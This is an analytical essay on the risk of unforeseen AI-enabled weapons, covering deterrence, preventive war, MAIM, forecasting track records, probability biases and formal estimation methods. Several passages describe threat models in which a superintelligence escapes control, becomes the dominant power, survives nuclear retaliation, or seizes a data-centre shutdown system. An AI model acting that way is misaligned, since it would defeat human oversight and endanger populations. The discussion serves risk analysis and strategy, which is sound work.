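All the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one country new military abilities faster than other countries can adapt. Hanging netting over roads or building decoy trucks is quick, but developing a new class of submarine takes well over a decade.

At times, one side has adapted too slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, this advantage never came close to making a US first strike safe.

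Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. A forecast like this assumes a certain pace of research. If sensing improved ten times faster, as in OpenAI's example, 20 years of progress at the ordinary pace would take two years, and the Navy could not replace its submarines in that time.

A secret advantage would be more dangerous than a visible one. Other countries would notice thousands of new satellites, but they might not notice that a rival's AI had become much better at analysing data the rival already collected. New software for finding launchers therefore seems a more plausible surprise than a new physical weapon. The attacker would still have to destroy every launcher it found.

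AI might help a country hide its nuclear forces as much as it helps an enemy find them. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and AI that inserts false images into satellite data. It concludes that any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise for the country that has it. A country that cannot tell whether it is ahead has good reason not to attack.

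### When the attacker is not a state

An AI system acting on its own would have no cities or population to lose, so nuclear threats might not restrain it. People could threaten its computers, but less credibly if it was running in many countries, including their own. The threat would also be useless if nobody knew the system was hostile. The Modern War Institute notes that an advanced AI might have a will of its own, unlike the doomsday machine that Cold War strategists worried would go off by accident. Deterrence theory is of little help here because strategists developed it for governments.

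A superintelligence that escaped control would also have no particular need to disarm anyone. A state that wants to conquer a nuclear power has to prevent retaliation, but an AI system might survive the retaliation, or benefit if two nuclear powers destroyed each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that an analysis of the AI race that considers only states is seriously incomplete, because such a system might become the dominant power. They do not show that this is likely, but if it happened, the secure submarines in Fearon's arguments would provide little protection.

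Deterrence also fails if the victim does not know whom to punish. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that everyone would know who had launched a large missile attack, but might never learn who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. An unforeseen weapon could be even harder to trace, because investigators would not know what signs to look for and might mistake its first effects for an accident or a natural disaster. The victim might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

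Secrecy is less useful to a government than to a group that only wants to cause destruction. A government that wants another country to surrender has to identify itself to make the demand, so the other country knows whom to retaliate against. A terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible can stay anonymous. Fearon expects the most serious effects of AGI on security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction or better propaganda. He has known kinds of weapon in mind, but deterrence would be no better at stopping such a group from using an unforeseen one.

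### How fear of a new weapon could start a war

Fear of a new weapon could cause a war even if the weapon is never built. A government that believes a rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack while it still can. This would be a preventive war, which a country starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may bear little relation to what it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Kreps collection, warns that a state in this position could feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

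In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite two precedents for considering a preventive attack. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases show only that fear can make people consider preventive war. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

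Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why fear of AI might not lead to war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A rival's AI programme could be hard to destroy, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

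A government might not be able to detect the arrival of superintelligence. Britain and the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust. According to the Modern War Institute, superintelligence is unlikely to leave an equivalent sign. A government could miss a real breakthrough or panic about an imaginary one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. No country would make such a bid because each would expect this response.

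In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney broke this argument into three steps and gave each a rough probability, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thought there was a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect.

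The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The result could be nuclear war or years of cyberattacks. These figures are one analyst's guesses, which Delaney would readily change, but even a much smaller probability would be a significant risk from a weapon that nobody had built.

Simple game theory also suggests that sabotage is tempting. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a model in which the United States and China each decide once whether to cooperate or sabotage. Both economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging, whether or not the other cooperates, so both sabotage. This result follows from the assumed payoffs. Real governments deal with each other for decades, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Later versions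 of the model include repeated decisions, wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes.

Fear could also make an accidental war more likely. Pimpale expects nuclear powers that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, before they can confirm it is real. Winter-Levy adds that these powers might let junior officers launch missiles in case the leaders cannot give the order. Each step makes a first strike less likely to succeed but makes it easier for a false alarm to start a war.

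### Reducing the fear

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to cope with a rival's lead in AI. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack did not have to fire its missiles at the first warning. Similarly, a country that could withstand whatever a rival's AI produced would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres.

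The strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack could not easily stop American progress, and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Its goal is neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that criticises MAIM, has a similar aim and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

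Resilience is one of the few defences that could work against an unforeseen weapon, because planners can build spare capacity and keep backup communications without knowing what is coming. It is less useful against a weapon that does its damage in a few hours or affects all the backups in the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises about a fictional "Robot Insurgency" likewise wanted stronger infrastructure, faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a response plan written before the crisis.

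Rideout and MAIM conflict on how well to protect data centres. MAIM requires that rivals be able to sabotage an AI project, and Delaney points out that anyone who wants this arrangement should avoid making data centres too secure. Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to survive an attack. If data centres were protected that well, a rival could no longer rely on sabotage to stop an American project, so a very frightened rival might attack before the protection was finished. Reassuring the rival would therefore matter as much as protecting the computers.

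Backup power, spare sites and strong defences would help protect data centres against foreign attack, but they could also make a hostile AI system running there harder to stop. Planners could reduce this problem by giving operators a reliable way to shut everything down, but a foreign saboteur or the AI system itself might then try to take control of the shutdown system.

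## How well people have foreseen new weapons

Most countermeasures work only against weapons that somebody has described, so it matters how often forecasters describe new weapons in time. Several researchers have checked which old forecasts came true. Some military forecasters did well by this measure, but it leaves out any weapon they never mentioned.

### Forecasts of military technology

In the 1990s, American writers on defence published many forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 of them in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Typical forecasts were that tanks would fire laser-guided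 shells and that unmanned ground vehicles would scout.

Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, and at least four scored each one. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

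Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, while those about physical things such as weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for use against targets in plain sight scored lowest, at 0.50. The overall score therefore overstates how well forecasters predicted weapons.

Kott and Perconti also left out everything nuclear, chemical or biological, and so excluded most of the weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Some of the 81 forecasts contradict each other. Peters's novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry one. However well the forecasts scored as a group, a planner reading both in 2000 would have had to guess which to believe.

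Scores also depend heavily on what counts as a success. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. But Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive close to the predicted date. A technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to appear between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. If it appeared after only 10 years, the forecast would count as a failure in their study but a success in Kott and Perconti's.

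O'Hanlon, of the Brookings Institution, has also graded his own forecasts. In his 2000 book he rated how much he expected 29 technologies to advance by 2020. A moderate advance meant an improvement of between a few percent and a few tens of percent. A high advance meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and a revolutionary one would let armed forces do something important that they previously could not even attempt. He expected revolutionary advances only in computer hardware and software, high advances in eight technologies and moderate ones in the other 19.

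In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon kept 19 of his 29 earlier ratings of how far military technologies would advance, or about two-thirds. However, the ten he changed included all eight of the technologies he had expected to make high advances. He judged that seven of them, including chemical sensors and biological weapons, had advanced only moderately, and that the eighth, robotics, had made revolutionary advances. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

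By these revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies advanced only moderately. Someone who wrote "moderate" beside every item in 2000 would have been right 24 times, five more than O'Hanlon, but would have missed computers and robotics, the only technologies on the list that turned out to be revolutionary. Most technologies change slowly most of the time, and a hit rate counts every technology equally, so a forecaster can get a high hit rate by always predicting little change, even if they miss the few exceptions.

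O'Hanlon thinks he underestimated robotics because he studied technologies one at a time. Drones became so useful because small, cheap computers improved many other parts at once. The wars after September 11, 2001, also gave the American armed forces urgent reasons to use drones that no one would have foreseen by studying engineering trends in 2000.

O'Hanlon did better when he could use physics to rule things out. He disagreed with writers in the 1990s who expected new sensors to make submarines easy to detect, because light and radio waves do not travel far through water and sonar was already a mature technology. In 2018 he found that submarines were probably still getting quieter faster than sonar was improving.

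### Famous futurists

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined whether forecasts for several decades ahead are useful. He reported the results of a project in which the consultancy Arb Research collected and scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Many of the predictions were for 50 or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 percent.

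The meaning of these rates depends on how surprising each prediction was at the time. Getting half right would be a remarkable record for surprising predictions but a poor one for obvious ones. Asimov and Clarke had similar hit rates, but Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions seemed far from obvious. He also thought it unfair to compare modern AI forecasts with these predictions, because he believed people had made the AI forecasts much more carefully.

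The programmer Dan Luu came to the opposite conclusion in *Futurist predictions*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing the forecasters himself. Some did very badly, including the physicist Michio Kaku, whose predictions were right 3 percent of the time. Luu takes this as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future in order to protect it, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

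Luu has the better method for choosing whom to score, since people may remember Asimov partly because he was often right. But we can't infer much about specialists from the low scores of popular futurists. Neither review concentrated on weapons, and the scores ranged from 3 percent to about half, so there is probably no single rate at which people foresee technology.

### What the forecasters never mentioned

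All these studies begin with a list of predictions, so they cannot count technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work and say it is common in research on technology forecasting.

A score of 0.76 on 81 forecasts is roughly equivalent to 62 of them coming true. With that same score, the forecasters would have described more than three-quarters of the important military technologies that appeared by 2020 if there were 80 of them, but only about a tenth if there were 600.

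O'Hanlon thinks the most important military development between 2000 and 2020 may have been the new vulnerability to cyberattack, which armed forces created by putting computers into everything they used. He had correctly predicted the revolution in computers but did not adequately anticipate this consequence. The omission did not lower his score because cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 technologies.

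Still, cyberattacks were already a known kind of weapon in 2000. Three years earlier, a National Security Agency team had broken into Pentagon computers during an exercise. O'Hanlon misjudged how much such attacks would matter.

Asimov's forecast had a similar gap. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use screens to see the person they were calling and to read documents and books. He had described some of what people would do with the internet, but Scientific American points out that he did not foresee the internet itself.

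Small drones could count as either a success or a failure of forecasting. Three of Kott and Perconti's five sources predicted that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground. Tracy could still be right that analysts failed to anticipate small drones, because many planners did not expect cheap commercial ones to matter as much as they did in Ukraine.

To measure properly how many weapons forecasters missed, a researcher would have to start from the weapons that did appear and search older writing for descriptions of each one. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for military technology. It would be difficult because, for every weapon, the researcher would have to decide how detailed a description must be to count, and hindsight would affect that judgment.

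Six famous surprise weapons of the two world wars allow a very rough version of this test. Poison gas and chaff were already known ideas, H. G. Wells had described armoured fighting vehicles in a 1903 short story, and rocket enthusiasts had written about long-range rockets for years before the V-2. Forecasters most clearly missed nerve agents, and they partly missed the atomic bomb. Six cases are too few to give a rate, but these two weapons were also the most lethal of the six for their weight. That may be a coincidence, or the largest jumps in destructive power may tend to come from effects that people have not yet discovered or understood.

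### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

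The institute published these results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The tournament also included three questions about AI scores on written tests. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and the experts gave 24.6 percent. This is a poor result, though the four questions are not independent tests because they all concern the same fast-moving technology. In 2026 the institute said recent results on AI tests suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

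The forecasters misjudged how soon an AI system would win a gold medal, an outcome the tournament question had already described to them. The results therefore do not show that forecasters fail to imagine whole kinds of technology. No tournament could easily test that, because somebody has to think of an outcome before writing a question about it.

But errors about speed do affect the danger from unforeseen weapons. If AI improves faster than experts expect, a system able to find such weapons could also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare general defences. In 2022, superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, so a government that relied on them would have planned for the wrong decade.

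### Why people underweight what is not listed

Even people who know that a list is incomplete tend to give too little probability to whatever is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, demonstrated this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to divide a failure into its possible causes. Their tree showed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches for specific causes, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief by vandals, and a seventh, the catch-all, labelled "all other problems".

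The researchers asked college students to imagine that a car had failed to start 100 times and to estimate how many failures came from each branch. Some students saw the full diagram, while others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so those causes belonged in the catch-all.

Students with the full diagram gave 7.8 percent to the catch-all and 39 percent to those three branches together. If the students with the shorter diagram had noticed what was missing, they would have given the catch-all the sum of these, about 46.8 percent. They gave it about 14 percent and divided the rest among the branches they could see.

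*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports two follow-up results that are more worrying for risk estimates. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore reduce people's estimate of the total danger, as well as the share they give to the catch-all.

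The experiment is only partly comparable to the problem of unforeseen weapons, because the researchers knew that their shorter diagram lacked something important, having removed it themselves. Nobody knows whether the list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe has a similar gap. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust a small number for the catch-all, but it doesn't show how large the number should be.

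The reason people make this mistake also matters, and *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust would be fairly reasonable for a diagram of a car, which people have been repairing for a century, but much less reasonable for a list of weapons that a superintelligence might invent.

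People are also generally too confident in their estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave a range they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, the range missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another study, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. If their errors had been independent, ranges that good would all miss less than 1 percent of the time. But the engineers were judging the same embankment, so one surprising property of the clay could have misled them all. A surprising fact about physics could mislead people estimating the risk from new weapons in the same way.

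### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the fault-tree results as part of a more general pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. Each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with an alternative B, they judge the probability of A to be

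s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is about what happens when someone unpacks a description, meaning that they replace a general phrase with a list of specific possibilities. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Together, the specific possibilities usually have more support than the general phrase alone, because they remind people of things they would not have thought of and make those things easier to imagine.

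For example, suppose someone assigns a support of 9 to the known routes to catastrophe and a support of 1 to "anything else". That person will give "anything else" a probability of 10 percent. Replacing the phrase with three specific possibilities, each with a support of 1, raises this to 3 out of 12, or 25 percent, without any new evidence.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, the students put the probability of a natural cause at 58 percent. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73 percent. The correct figure was about 92 percent, so judging the causes separately made the estimate more accurate.

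Unpacking made the estimate for unnatural causes worse. The students gave 32 percent to unnatural causes as a whole, but their separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent. The correct figure was about 8 percent. Unpacking usually raises an estimate, whether or not it was too low.

The effect also appeared when Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). Some doctors saw a list of two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

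Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues later showed in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004) that listing unusual examples can instead lower an estimate. People thought death from disease was less likely when the question mentioned a few uncommon diseases and "any other disease" than when it just said "disease". The examples seem to have drawn their attention away from the common diseases. Listing a few far-fetched weapons to make people take unknown weapons more seriously might likewise have the opposite effect.

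Strictly speaking, unpacking cannot correct estimates for unforeseen weapons because nobody can list them, whereas the researchers in the car experiment could restore the missing branches and see how large the catch-all should have been.

### Why vivid stories seem too likely

People make the opposite mistake when a danger is easy to picture. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism. They still made such errors when the researchers told them not to be influenced by how memorable or easy to imagine a cause was.

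Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group put the probability of a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent on average. Another group put the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year at 0.47 percent on average. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the second scenario includes the first.

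The same thing could happen with stories about superintelligence. The exact sequence of events in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about an engineered disease must be much less likely than some kind of AI takeover. But a reader may find takeover more plausible after reading the story, because it is easier to picture than the general claim.

Repeated discussion can have a similar effect. In the 1970s biologists warned that new methods for combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous microbes. According to Slovic and colleagues, leading researchers soon regretted drawing attention to what they considered a remote risk, because the public debate produced ever more frightening scenarios without new evidence. People who spend their careers thinking about AI catastrophes may be influenced in the same way, although they also know more about the subject than most of their critics.

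One person can easily make both mistakes, giving too much probability to an engineered plague and too little to everything not on the list. Estimates of the risk from unforeseen weapons may therefore depend on what people have just read or been asked. Someone who has just estimated the risks from six known weapons will probably give the catch-all category a low probability. The same person might well give it a higher one if they had first read Yudkowsky's example of the medieval craftsman and the air conditioner, although the example contains no evidence about how many weapons remain to be discovered.

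## Ways to put a probability on something not yet conceived

A formal method might make estimates depend less on what the forecaster has just read. The standard one is Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster gives each hypothesis on a list a probability. As evidence comes in, the probabilities rise for hypotheses that made it likely and fall for the others. The listed probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so the probability of a hypothesis that is not on the list stays at zero, however well it fits the evidence.

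Most physicists who studied Fermi's uranium experiments after 1934 had several ideas about which new heavy elements he had made, and more data could only shift their confidence from one element to another. Someone had to think of fission before any evidence could count in its favour. The philosopher Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that orthodox Bayesianism has no rule for how people should respond to a completely new possibility, because it treats all learning as updating earlier beliefs.

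### A hypothesis for everything else

The simplest fix is to add a catch-all to the list, as the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed for scientific theories in 1970. If someone thinks of a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share.

Nobody can calculate how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose soldiers fall ill and their doctors give 60 percent to a known germ, 30 percent to a known poison and 10 percent to something else. Then a symptom appears that the germ causes in 10 percent of cases and the poison in 40 percent. Multiplying the two figures for each cause gives 0.06 for the germ and 0.12 for the poison, so the poison is now twice as likely as the germ. But the probability of "something else" could be anywhere from zero to 36 percent, depending on how often an unknown cause would produce the symptom, which the doctors cannot work out.

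In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all makes sense. To understand "all the other ways the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which they lack. Steele and Stefánsson prefer a "subjective catch-all", which covers only what people suspect they have left out. People can have good grounds for this suspicion if they have learned that they tend to miss things in situations that are new to them or very complex. Steele and Stefánsson consider radical technological change a prime example of both.

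Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government might expect the plan to do more good than harm in every case it can describe, but still reject it for fear of a side effect that nobody has described. An observer could roughly estimate from this decision how much the government fears unknown effects. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) formalised this reasoning in a model in which people's choices reveal how likely they think unknown consequences are. Similarly, a country's spending on general defences is a clue to how seriously it takes unforeseen weapons. The models measure beliefs but cannot show whether those beliefs are correct.

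The history of science gives one reason not to set the catch-all close to zero. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are the nineteenth-century theories of heredity proposed by Darwin, Galton and Weismann, and fission also fits the pattern well. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

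Stanford's argument gives a reason to expect unconceived theories, but it doesn't give a probability. It is also about theories, most of which have not led to new weapons. Carroll could accept that something will eventually replace today's physics and still maintain that the replacement will make the same predictions about ordinary matter.

### When a new possibility turns up

Other work asks what should happen to a person's existing probabilities once a new possibility appears. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative sizes. If A and B cannot both be true, then

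P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it.

Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 60 percent chance that the next global catastrophe would be an engineered pandemic and a 40 percent chance that it would be a nuclear war. After reading the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, this person gives them a 10 percent chance of being the next one. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two fall to 54 and 36 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

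In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson deny that rational people must always follow this rule, because a new possibility can change how someone understands the old ones. The person in the example might conclude from the mirror bacteria that biologists are worse at noticing dangers than they had seemed, and so consider engineered pandemics more likely relative to nuclear war. That would be reasonable, but it would break the rule. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no clear line between the beliefs that a new idea affects and those it doesn't. Roussos suggests first working out how the set of possibilities has changed, and only then assigning probabilities.

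Reverse Bayesianism does not supply the 10 percent, which is the important number for unforeseen weapons. The person in the example had to choose it, and could do so only after somebody had described the danger. Sinclair-Desgagné's table of things and properties does not supply it either, because it shows where to search without using probabilities.

### Counting what has turned up only once

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often new things will appear without knowing what they are. Alan Turing found a way to do this at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next find will be of a new kind is roughly

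n₁ / N

where N is the number of finds so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If a birdwatcher has seen 200 birds and ten species appear only once in the notebook, the next bird has about a 5 percent chance of being a new species.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside each of the 200 birds in turn and check whether the other 199 include one of the same species. They do, except for the ten birds whose species was seen only once. So in ten of the 200 cases, the bird set aside would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

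The method gives much less stable answers for weapons, because the answers depend on how the weapons are grouped. A sample from the two world wars could consist of six surprise weapons: poison gas, tanks, chaff, the V-2, nerve agents and the atomic bomb. If each is its own kind, all six kinds have appeared once, and the method gives a 100 percent chance that the next surprise weapon will be a new kind. Grouping gas with nerve agents as poisons leaves four kinds seen once, which gives 67 percent. Also grouping tanks with the V-2 as ways to deliver ordinary explosive leaves only two, chaff and the atomic bomb, which gives 33 percent.

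Six finds would be too few even if everyone agreed on the labels. The method also assumes that finds come at random from a population that stays the same, but weapon designers look for things their rivals have not prepared for. It treats all new kinds alike, so chaff counts for as much as the atomic bomb. Good and Turing's method would be more useful for flaws in software, because security teams have sorted many thousands of them into categories. The teams could use it to estimate how often to expect a flaw of a new kind, though not how much damage the flaw would do.

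### Base rates

Another approach is to count how many unforeseen weapons appeared over a long period and assume they will keep appearing at a similar rate. Calendar years are a poor unit for this if AI speeds up research. An alternative is the research-equivalent year, which is the amount of technical progress made in an average year of the twentieth century. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, that decade will contain 100 research-equivalent years.

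Suppose that unforeseen weapons important enough to transform warfare appear independently of one another at a steady rate of λ per research-equivalent year. The chance of seeing none in the next H years is then e^(−λH). Nobody knows λ, so the calculation starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for its possible values before looking at the record. A common choice for someone who knows very little is the Jeffreys prior, which here is proportional to 1/√λ. Updating it on k such weapons in the past T years, and averaging over the values of λ that remain plausible, gives

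chance of at least one in the next H years = 1 − (T / (T + H))^(k + 0.5)

The 0.5 comes from the prior, which has the same effect as adding half a weapon to the record. The table shows the results for a record of 100 years.

| Unforeseen weapons in the past 100 research-equivalent years (k) | Next 10 years | Next 100 years | Next 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 65% | 88% |
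| 3 | 28% | 91% | 99% |

These percentages are for the arrival of a weapon, which is much more common than a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing a global catastrophe. If one in ten of these new weapons eventually caused one, weapons of that kind would appear at a tenth of the overall rate. The chance of at least one appearing in the next 100 years would then be the same as the chance of any new weapon appearing in the next ten, or 13 percent for k = 1. But the one-in-ten figure is made up, and there is no record from which to estimate it.

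The answer depends largely on who chooses k. Most people would probably choose 1, because the fission bomb was unforeseen in 1930, but someone who thinks Wells described it well enough would choose 0. Counting nerve agents as well as the bomb gives 2, though nobody knows whether they would have transformed warfare, and a generous judge could find a third case. The same history can therefore give a probability anywhere from 29 percent (k = 0) to 91 percent (k = 3) over the next 100 research-equivalent years.

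The estimate also depends on the starting date. With a record from 1925 to 2025, which includes the atomic bomb, the formula gives 65 percent. Starting just after Hiroshima leaves roughly 80 years with no such weapon and lowers the estimate to 33 percent. People may pick 1925 because they know the bomb is coming, but starting in 1945 leaves out the only clear case.

With so few cases, the prior also strongly affects the result. If k is 0, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 50 percent instead of 29. A prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude gives practically zero, because it allows the rate to be arbitrarily small. If k is 3, the three priors nearly agree, giving 94, 91 and 88 percent.

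The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because discoveries may run out. For example, a second jump in energy per kilogram as large as the one from chemical explosives to fission is impossible. If unforeseen weapons now appear half as often per unit of progress, the 65 percent estimate falls to 46 percent. But a superintelligence might find things that human researchers would have missed at any speed. If it doubled the rate, the estimate would rise to 81 percent.

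In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff counts past inventions instead of years. He asks how likely a threatening new invention is to cause human extinction, given that no earlier one has. With a Jeffreys prior and n such inventions so far, the expected probability for the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). His results range from 0.61 percent to 6.33 percent, which correspond to 81 and about seven past inventions, respectively. He acknowledges that he judged subjectively which inventions would have seemed threatening, and that the results depend heavily on the prior because no invention has yet caused human extinction.

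Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the set of past cases that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which comparisons someone has to rely on to get a high or low number. That defence is fair, and it also applies to the choice of k. Someone who claims that the chance of an unforeseen weapon is over 90 percent should be able to name about three such weapons from the past.

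### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physics arguments, such as Carroll's against new forces, can produce very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such numbers at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the expert's reasoning is sound. If C is the catastrophe, S means that the reasoning is sound and F that it is flawed, then

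P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | F) × P(F)

Suppose an official report gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's reasoning is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The reader's total probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the official figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

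Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age was wrong because his theory left out nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about yet.

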